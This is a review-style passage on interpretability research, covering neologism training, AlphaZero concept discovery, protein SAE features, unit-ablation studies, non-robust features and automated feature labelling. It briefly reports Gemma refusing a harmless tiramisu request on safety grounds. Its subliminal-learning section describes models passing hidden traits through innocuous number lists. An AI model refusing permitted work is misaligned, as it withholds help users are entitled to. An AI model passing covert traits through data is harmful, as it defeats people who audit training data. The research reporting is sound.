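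Both of these words were meant to teach a human concept to a machine. Only the third experiment went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on its highest- and lowest-rated responses. Gemma's own ratings averaged 3.8 when they asked for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" responses and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" ones, although training had never included "not". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not $\text{good}_M$, Gemma refused on safety grounds.

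The ratings show that the word captures some of Gemma's standard of quality and that it combines with ordinary English. What the word taught people is less clear. The researchers noticed that Gemma gives low ratings to refusals and to responses that dispute a question's premise, even when the refusal or objection is justified. This is useful to know, but they could have learned it by reading the rated responses, without training a word. Later work has mostly continued to teach models rather than people. *Skill Neologisms*, for example, trains new tokens that stand for procedures.

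### Models that describe their new words

One way for people to learn what a trained word means is to ask the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in a later model, Gemma-3-4B, and then asked it for synonyms and descriptions. The training data included no descriptions of the words. When asked about a word trained on incorrect answers, the model wrote that such answers are "like a digital shrug".

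A fluent description may still be wrong, so the researchers put each one into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. For the long descriptions, they asked Gemma a dozen questions about each word, and a Gemini model condensed the replies into an instruction. In the table, 0% means Gemma's behaviour didn't change from normal, and 100% means it matched the training examples.

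| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked although people would not have chosen them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. This is a small example of models and people using an English word differently, and anyone who reads about it can start using "lack"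 as the models do.

A weakness of the test is that a description can have the right effect on the score without capturing the concept. The description that scored 127% for wrong answers called for random strings of characters, refusals to engage and misspellings. Those instructions produce answers even more wrong than the training examples, but they describe a broken chatbot, whereas the training examples were incorrect answers.

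### Could a long description do the same job?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even if existing English words can describe any concept, because the descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. People often extend their knowledge by combining concepts they have, and a paragraph can describe what no single word does. But people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would communicate badly, and they would have no word to combine with "boat" to form "houseboat".

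The experiments support the objection more than this reply suggests. Long descriptions had 83% of the intended effect on average, compared with 92% for the trained words, but the whole difference came from one concept, the frequent use of "like". On the other six concepts, the descriptions averaged 92% and the words 90%. The failure with "like" also has little to do with the limits of English, since "use the word 'like' often" describes the concept well.

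*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared trained words with ordinary instructions, using the model Mistral 7B. A word for short answers did about as well as a plain instruction, scoring 95.5% against 94.8% on the same kind of scale. For answers suited to children, the word scored only 69.2%, while the instruction reached 85.7%. When a prompt contained both words, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%, which counts against the claim that new words are valuable because they combine.

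All these concepts began as English instructions, so the experiments could hardly have found one that English can't express. The most interesting exception is a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained on answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. The concept has an exact mathematical definition, but it is hard to say what such answers look like. With five examples in the prompt, 28% of Gemma's answers met the definition, compared with 67% with the trained word. The researchers also trained words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, using examples that asked for several properties at once. When a prompt asked for all three properties, the words had a combined score of 0.48, against 0.39 for examples in the prompt. This is fair evidence that a trained word can convey something that a few examples don't, and that words can be combined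 if they are trained for it. But the experiment did not compare the word with a written description, and it taught the concept to Gemma, not to a person.

The objection also conflates describing a concept with being able to use it. A chess fork is a move in which one piece attacks two others at once. Beginners can understand that definition but still miss forks until they have practised on many positions. If machine concepts are similar, the hard part of learning them will be the practice, whatever people call them.

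### Finding chess concepts without labels

In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues tried to teach people through practice alone. Earlier research had started from human concepts, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of them could be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people lack, so nobody could supply labelled examples.

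They used AlphaZero's own judgement in place of labels. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations of a game. At each position the search finds a line of play it prefers, along with others it considers inferior. If a concept motivates the preferred line, its direction should be more active there. Writing $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ for the activations after *t* moves in the preferred and inferior lines, Schut and colleagues look for a vector *v* that solves

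$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T.$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, the same L1 measure that keeps some SAEs sparse. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition as written, so a practical version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

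Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has two neurons. The preferred line gives activations (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the inferior one gives (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (3, −1). The smallest vector that satisfies both conditions is (0.5, 0), which gives the second neuron no weight.

Some good plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also added inferior lines that branch off one or more moves later, to make it less likely that a vector reflects noise or mixes several concepts. They chose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

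### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The method produces many vectors, some of which represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues collected positions that satisfied its conditions and trained a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, on some of them. Before training, the student agreed with the final version's first choice of move on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They then tested the trained student on positions it had not seen. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

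Students that trained on a concept's positions improved faster than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also did better when the test used random positions. So the concept's positions were good teaching material, but part of what the students learned from them was chess in general.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games by human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both through AlphaZero and found the main directions in each set of activations, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for human ones. They then measured how well *k* directions from each set could reconstruct a concept vector:

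$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_\beta \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\|^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\|^2.$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.4 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.1. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

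In the two layers Schut and colleagues searched, AlphaZero's games also covered more independent directions than human games did, 8,269 against 7,857 in one and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people don't. This evidence is indirect because the filter measures what people play. Grandmasters may know an idea but not play it because they think it is bad or because it rarely comes up against human opponents.

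### The test on four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, reasoning that the strongest players had the best chance of learning something beyond existing human knowledge. Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

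| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

All four improved, and the overall success rate nearly doubled. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, since this pattern of gains and losses implies one of at least 0.3. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and ask for a larger one.

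A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. Random assignment of puzzles to the two tests guards against a deliberate imbalance, but with so few puzzles, the second set could well have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely for players who routinely look for unobvious ideas. The study needed a second group of grandmasters who spent the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did.

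The chess study attempted what is called *ultra-strong* machine learning. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988 that the most demanding kind of learning machine should be able to teach people what it has learned. By the paper's test, the teaching succeeds if people can then solve problems they could not solve before. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) ran such a test with the comparison groups that the chess study lacked. Participants learned by themselves, with explanations generated with a language model, or with short explanations by human experts. They practised choosing informative tests on electrical circuits, and the researchers then examined them on two related kinds of problem. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

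### New concepts or new combinations?

Even if the grandmasters learned what Schut and colleagues hoped, it may not have been a new concept. The researchers say that the discovered concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to e3. That weakness later let White give up the queen (conventionally worth nine points) for a knight and a bishop (six points together) and still stand better. The sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

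Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward, and called a move in another of its puzzles useful but one of its ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common. They linked its vector to vectors for named concepts and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which give some idea of what it involves but don't define it.

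They reply that any description in ordinary language will sound like a mixture of existing concepts, because it can only use existing words. That is reasonable, since a fork is also a combination of simpler ideas and is still a concept. But it means that a description can't settle whether a concept is new. A better test, which doesn't require settling that, is whether knowing the combination helps people find moves they would otherwise miss. The chess study offers encouraging but weak evidence that it does.

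### Protein features and missing annotations

In biology, researchers can compare a model's features with an independent record. Protein language models train on amino acid sequences much as other language models train on text, and databases such as Swiss-Prot list the known parts and functions of many proteins. *InterPLM* (2024) used SAEs to find features in such a model and examined cases where a latent was active but Swiss-Prot had no matching entry.

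Latent 939 responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix annotation. The exception had a closely similar sequence around the same point, and a second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for it. Another latent picked out proteins that lacked a label for a part called Peptidase S1, and other databases confirmed that they have this part. A third indicated possible binding sites for certain molecules on proteins that have no binding sites on record, but these still need checking.

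The latents were correct in cases where Swiss-Prot was incomplete, which is useful to biologists. But these cases were new instances of known concepts. Biologists already had the word "Nudix" and had even applied it to the protein in question.

Many protein features match no concept in the Swiss-Prot database. *RumiFold* (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the internal values of a model that predicts protein structure and function. Only 13.7% of the active latents matched one of more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. The true figure is probably higher, because a missing annotation counts against a match. The unmatched latents could include undiscovered biology, mixtures of known features, or patterns of no biological interest. The researchers did not change any latent to test its effect.

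By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of the same size, for which GPT-5 wrote detailed biological descriptions of all 16,384 latents. The two dictionaries come from different models, but the standards for labeling latents also differ. A language model can write a description of any latent, including one that matches nothing in a database. To get a new biological concept from one of the unmatched latents, someone would have to work out what the proteins that activate it share and confirm it in the laboratory.

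## Do networks rely on the features people can name?

The RumiFold study left open whether the protein model needs the many latents that matched no Swiss-Prot concept, and the same question remains open for other networks. If a network's outputs depend mostly on features that people can name, researchers who start from names miss little. Otherwise, they could label thousands of units correctly and still not know how the network works. Experiments since 2018 have given evidence for both possibilities, partly because few of them measured nameability directly.

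### Removing class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether the units that look most meaningful in an image classifier are the ones it needs. They averaged each unit's activity over the images in each class and computed a class-selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

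where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that is active only on cats scores 1, and a unit that is equally active on every class scores 0. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. An imaginary unit that averages 1 on each animal and 0 on each vehicle would have an average of 5/9 over the other nine classes, so it would score only 0.29.

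Morcos and colleagues then ablated one unit at a time by fixing its output at zero and measured how much the network's error rose on test images. They compared each unit's selectivity with this damage using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, where units are more selective, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

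They concluded that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading. But they tested selectivity only for whole classes, and said the result might not hold for units that respond to narrower features.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a finished network loses a unit it was trained with. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself, using

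$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}.$$

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With no penalty, an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of test images correctly. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the unpenalised network. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of 20 and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. With α = 5, the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy fell to about 25%.

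A network could avoid the penalty by moving its class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective combination they could find. Its selectivity also fell as they strengthened the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Class-selective directions therefore seem to have remained near the output.

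A later study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), also found a difference between the last layers and the rest. It followed a 50-layer network through training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start lowered accuracy, but penalising it only after the first pass made little difference. The researchers call the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers "vestigial". In the last group, however, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones.

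### Damage to particular classes

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Picking out the worst of 365 results exaggerates the typical damage, but chance would not explain why the affected classes match what the unit responds to.

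Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how its removal affects overall accuracy, but found that it is a good guide to the damage done to the worst-affected class. They also used the intersection-over-union score from Network Dissection, which measures nameability more directly because it compares a unit with named concepts. Removing units that matched a concept well did less damage to overall accuracy than removing units that matched poorly, but more damage to the worst-affected class.

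In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) examined 597 selective AlexNet units whose removal improved overall performance. Removing one typically made the network slightly worse at the category that unit was selective for and slightly better at the others. When they deleted many units at once, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units did best.

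Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, worked in the opposite direction. They first ranked units by how much damage removing them did, then looked at what the units responded to. In a different network trained on the same 365 kinds of place, the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

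| Units kept in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other places (guessing gives 50%) | Choosing among all 365 places |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class cut accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Units important to many classes matched named concepts more closely than units important to one class or none.

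One reason for caution is that people chose the 365 classes, and detecting snow obviously helps a network recognise ski resorts. Bau and colleagues partly addressed this by studying networks that learn to generate images without labels. In one that generates images of churches, removing 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. The network also filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered.

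Some language models also depend heavily on a few nameable units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and stores information in memory cells. They removed each of its 1,300 units in turn and tested whether the network still rated the correct verb form as more likely in sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Removing unit 988 cut accuracy on such sentences from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing. When the subject was plural and the nearer noun singular, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. The units store whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb arrives.

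Other results on language are mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite Dalvi and others (2019), who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. They also cite Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), who removed the "sentiment neuron" with no clear effect on performance.

### Why the ablation results conflict

Removing one unit measures how hard it is to replace, which can differ from how much the network uses it. Suppose two units both detect snow, and a later layer recognises a ski resort when their sum exceeds 0.5. For a picture of a snowy ski resort, each unit has the value 1. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the network still recognises the resort, but removing both leaves 0 and it doesn't. Tested one at a time, both units look useless, even though the network needs the feature they both detect.

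Similarly, removing a single unit from the LSTM did little harm on short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", because many other units also encoded the subject's grammatical number. But those units encoded the number of the most recent noun, so they could not replace units 776 and 988 when another noun came between the subject and the verb.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, looked for such substitutes in image classifiers. They generated an image that strongly activated one unit while suppressing the others in its layer, and counted how many of the others still responded more strongly. In a small CIFAR-10 network, selective units had more potential substitutes, especially in the early layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed no such relationship. Redundancy may therefore explain Morcos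 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result better than their ImageNet result, though highly selective units mattered no more than others in both. Leavitt and Morcos also report that Amjad and others (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when removing single units, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when removing units cumulatively.

Superposition can make unselective neurons important even when every feature has a name. In the earlier arrangement of three features in two neurons, setting the second neuron to zero makes the second and third features both produce the activation (−½, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. The damage is large because the neuron carried two features, either of which might be an ordinary one such as snow. This is one reason to test learned directions instead of neurons. Another is that people find learned directions somewhat easier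 to interpret.

Class selectivity is only a proxy for nameability. The imaginary animal unit scored 0.29 although one word describes it perfectly, while a faint pattern of pixels that occurred only in pictures of trucks would score 1 even if nobody could say what it was. A low score can have several causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes polysemantic neurons from neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of the variables in a task.

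The networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained may have lost their "cat" units and kept units for fur, wheels and snow. Leavitt and Morcos mention Ukita (2018), in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective units. Orientation is easy to name, but many classes share the same orientations.

These studies mostly used image classifier designs from before 2017, and they don't show what share of a modern language model's features is nameable. More recently, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) models features as competing for room and concludes that those which reduce the network's error most are worth representing cleanly, while less important ones stay mixed in superposition. If this is right, the features that are easiest to isolate matter more than average. But people may still have no word for a cleanly represented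 feature.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Classifiers use some features that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often alter patterns that predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously treated such errors as flaws unrelated to the real task.

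In their definitions, a feature is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, and the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change δ to each image,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

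A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Standard training rewards any useful feature, so it doesn't favor ears or tails over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and pick a class at random, for example "cat".
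2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels the photograph "cat".
3. Save it with the label "cat", although any person would still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on many such pictures and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier reached good accuracy on the real photographs. It could learn almost nothing from the dogs and cats visible in its training pictures, because the labels were chosen without regard to them. It must have learned from the tiny changes, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. The researchers also made a version in which all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so that anything a person could see in a picture pointed to the wrong answer.

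This is good evidence that image classifiers can use predictive features that people don't notice. It doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier uses them when visible features such as ears and tails are available too. Even if people can't see a pattern, they might be able to describe it exactly with a mathematical filter.

Researchers have since debated how many adversarial examples the theory explains. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that use no such features and from which a new classifier cannot learn to generalise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

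The same paper re-examined another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on the cleaned images had produced a classifier that resisted attack. In the 2026 tests, such a classifier got 2.0% of images right under attack at one perturbation size, compared with 61.6% for a classifier trained directly against attacks. The evidence for useful patterns that people can't see doesn't depend on the cleaned images, because the relabelling experiment is separate.

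### Subliminal learning

Language models can also learn from patterns that people would not notice in their training data. Cloud and others (2025) reported that one model could pass a trait to another through text with no visible connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the resulting lists, which contained only numbers. This copy became more likely to choose cats when asked about its favourite animal.

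Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on how the student is trained. They varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many weights it adds. For most animals, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. They saw no effect for dolphins at any rank, and none in the Llama 3.1 model they tested.

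The effect depended just as much on the prompt. The model Qwen2.5-7B originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." With no opening instruction, it did so in 12.9%. Switching off the added weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

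Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on traits dependably. Their evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Cloud and others found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them, so it isn't clear that the explanation applies to those models.

Schrodi and others (2025), cited by Nief and colleagues, partly traced the signal to the points in the lists where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits. Hiding those digits during training eliminated the effect.

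Subliminal learning shows that someone could read all of a model's training data and still miss what it will learn. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on unnamed features, because a preference for wolves is easy to name, and the student may represent it with an ordinary "wolf" direction. People can't see the connection between that preference and the choice of digits. This connection may depend on details the teacher and student share because they started as the same model.

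### Readable latents with little effect

A network may also ignore a feature that people can easily name. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer language models on artificial languages. They had written the grammars, so they knew which properties the models needed to track. One language was a small fragment of English. Another consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, in which the words so far determine how many more expressions are needed to finish. More than 99% of the models' output was valid.

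SAEs trained on these models learned latents that looked easy to interpret. One was active only on adjectives, and another was active exactly when one more expression was needed. To test the adjective latent, the researchers fixed it at ten values, from minus to plus its largest observed magnitude, while the model wrote sentences. The mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives barely changed, and the sentences stayed as grammatical as before. Changing the second latent had no visible effect either. In four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote exactly that many whether the latent was set to its minimum, zero or its maximum.

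Redundancy could explain why setting the counting latent to zero had no effect, since other latents may also have tracked the count. It is a less convincing explanation for why setting the latent to its maximum also had no effect, because that value should have indicated that exactly one expression remained. Either the next layer hardly uses the latent's direction, or other signals outweigh it.

Menon and colleagues then added a term to the SAE's training that rewards latents for having predictable effects. Raising the new adjective latent produced more nouns, as it should in a language where only nouns can follow adjectives. But the method found such latents only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and large changes to the latents made the sentences ungrammatical.

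These models are tiny, and some latents in large language models do steer the model's output well. But the experiment shows that a good match between a latent and a concept does not guarantee that the latent has an effect. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) similarly finds that more active units are generally more important, but that many highly active units matter little to the task.

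### An experiment that would settle the question

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe part of a better test in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If a network relies on single neurons that detect curves, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network spreads the feature over many neurons, removing the direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any one neuron.

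Answering this question would also require a measure of nameability. Researchers could train a dictionary on a language model's activations and score how nameable each latent is, using machine-written descriptions of at most 30 words. They could then split the latents into nameable and unnamed groups, matched for how often the latents are active and how large their values are. Without this matching, removing one group might do more damage just because its latents are active more often. Researchers would have to count any part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct as unnamed, or test it separately.

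They would then replace the values in each group with their averages, one group at a time, and measure how much performance drops on each of many tasks, because an overall average could hide a large drop on a few of them. Replacing a whole group at once also prevents one nameable latent from compensating for the loss of another.

| Removing the nameable group | Removing the unnamed group | What the network relies on |
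|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Small loss | Mainly nameable features |
| Small loss | Large loss | Mainly unnamed features |
| Large loss | Large loss | Both |
| Small loss | Small loss | Either group, since each can replace the other |

Repeating the experiment with a 300-word limit on descriptions would help explain any reliance on unnamed features. If many important latents became nameable, that would suggest they had only needed longer descriptions. If they remained unnamed, researchers would next try mathematical descriptions, and then look for concepts that people don't yet have.

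## Does a label say what a feature does?

Sorting a model's latents into nameable and unnamed ones would require a label for every latent, and language models usually write these labels. The advantages of a name all depend on the label being right. If a latent labelled "refusal" actually activates on apologies, a researcher who trusts the label will test the latent on the wrong texts and expect the wrong effect from steering.

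### How language models write and score labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced what became the standard method, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to label neurons in a much older model, GPT-2 XL. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts and pick out some that activate the feature, usually the ones that activate it most.
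2. Show these texts to a language model, along with the feature's value on each token, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
3. Give the description to a language model that hasn't seen the values, ask it to predict them on a set of texts, and compare its predictions with the real values.

In the original version of the third step, called simulation, the model predicts a value $\hat a_t$ for every token *t*. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values $a_t$:

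$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 2, 8 and 0 on the words "She drinks coffee daily". A model given only the sentence and the label "coffee" might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values.

Predicting a feature's activation on every token is expensive, so later researchers mostly ask yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using both, because a label that gives the right token but leaves out the context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, this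 could happen with the label "the word 'bank'" if the feature is active on that word only in texts about rivers. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its own method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier ones.

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

A label can be wrong in two ways. It may cover texts that don't activate the feature, or the feature may be active on texts that the label doesn't cover. Precision measures the first kind of error and recall the second:

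$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that are covered and active}}{\text{texts that are covered}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that are covered and active}}{\text{texts that are active}}.$$

Here is an invented latent that responds to ceremonies of all kinds but has the label "weddings". The table sorts 1,000 texts.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| About a wedding | 19 | 1 |
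| Not about a wedding | 81 | 899 |

The label's precision is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Its recall is only 19 out of 100, because the latent is also active on 81 texts about funerals, graduations and other ceremonies.

Now suppose weddings activate the latent most strongly, and the researcher tests the label on the ten texts that activate the latent most and ten random inactive ones. All ten active texts are about weddings. The one wedding text that doesn't activate the latent has about a 1% chance of being among the ten inactive ones, so the label will almost always score 20 out of 20. If the researcher had picked the ten active texts at random, the label would have scored about 12.

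Random inactive texts can hide the other kind of error, in which a label covers too much. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues scored each label on five of the most active texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts will reveal the mistake is only 0.5%.

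Some later work samples more widely. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the labelling model receives 40 texts that activate the latent, four from each of ten levels of activity. The paper compares SAEs with transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. When latents were only weakly active, labels stayed more accurate for transcoder latents than for SAE latents, which suggests that more of the SAE latents had a second meaning at those levels.

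### Scores for GPT-2 neurons

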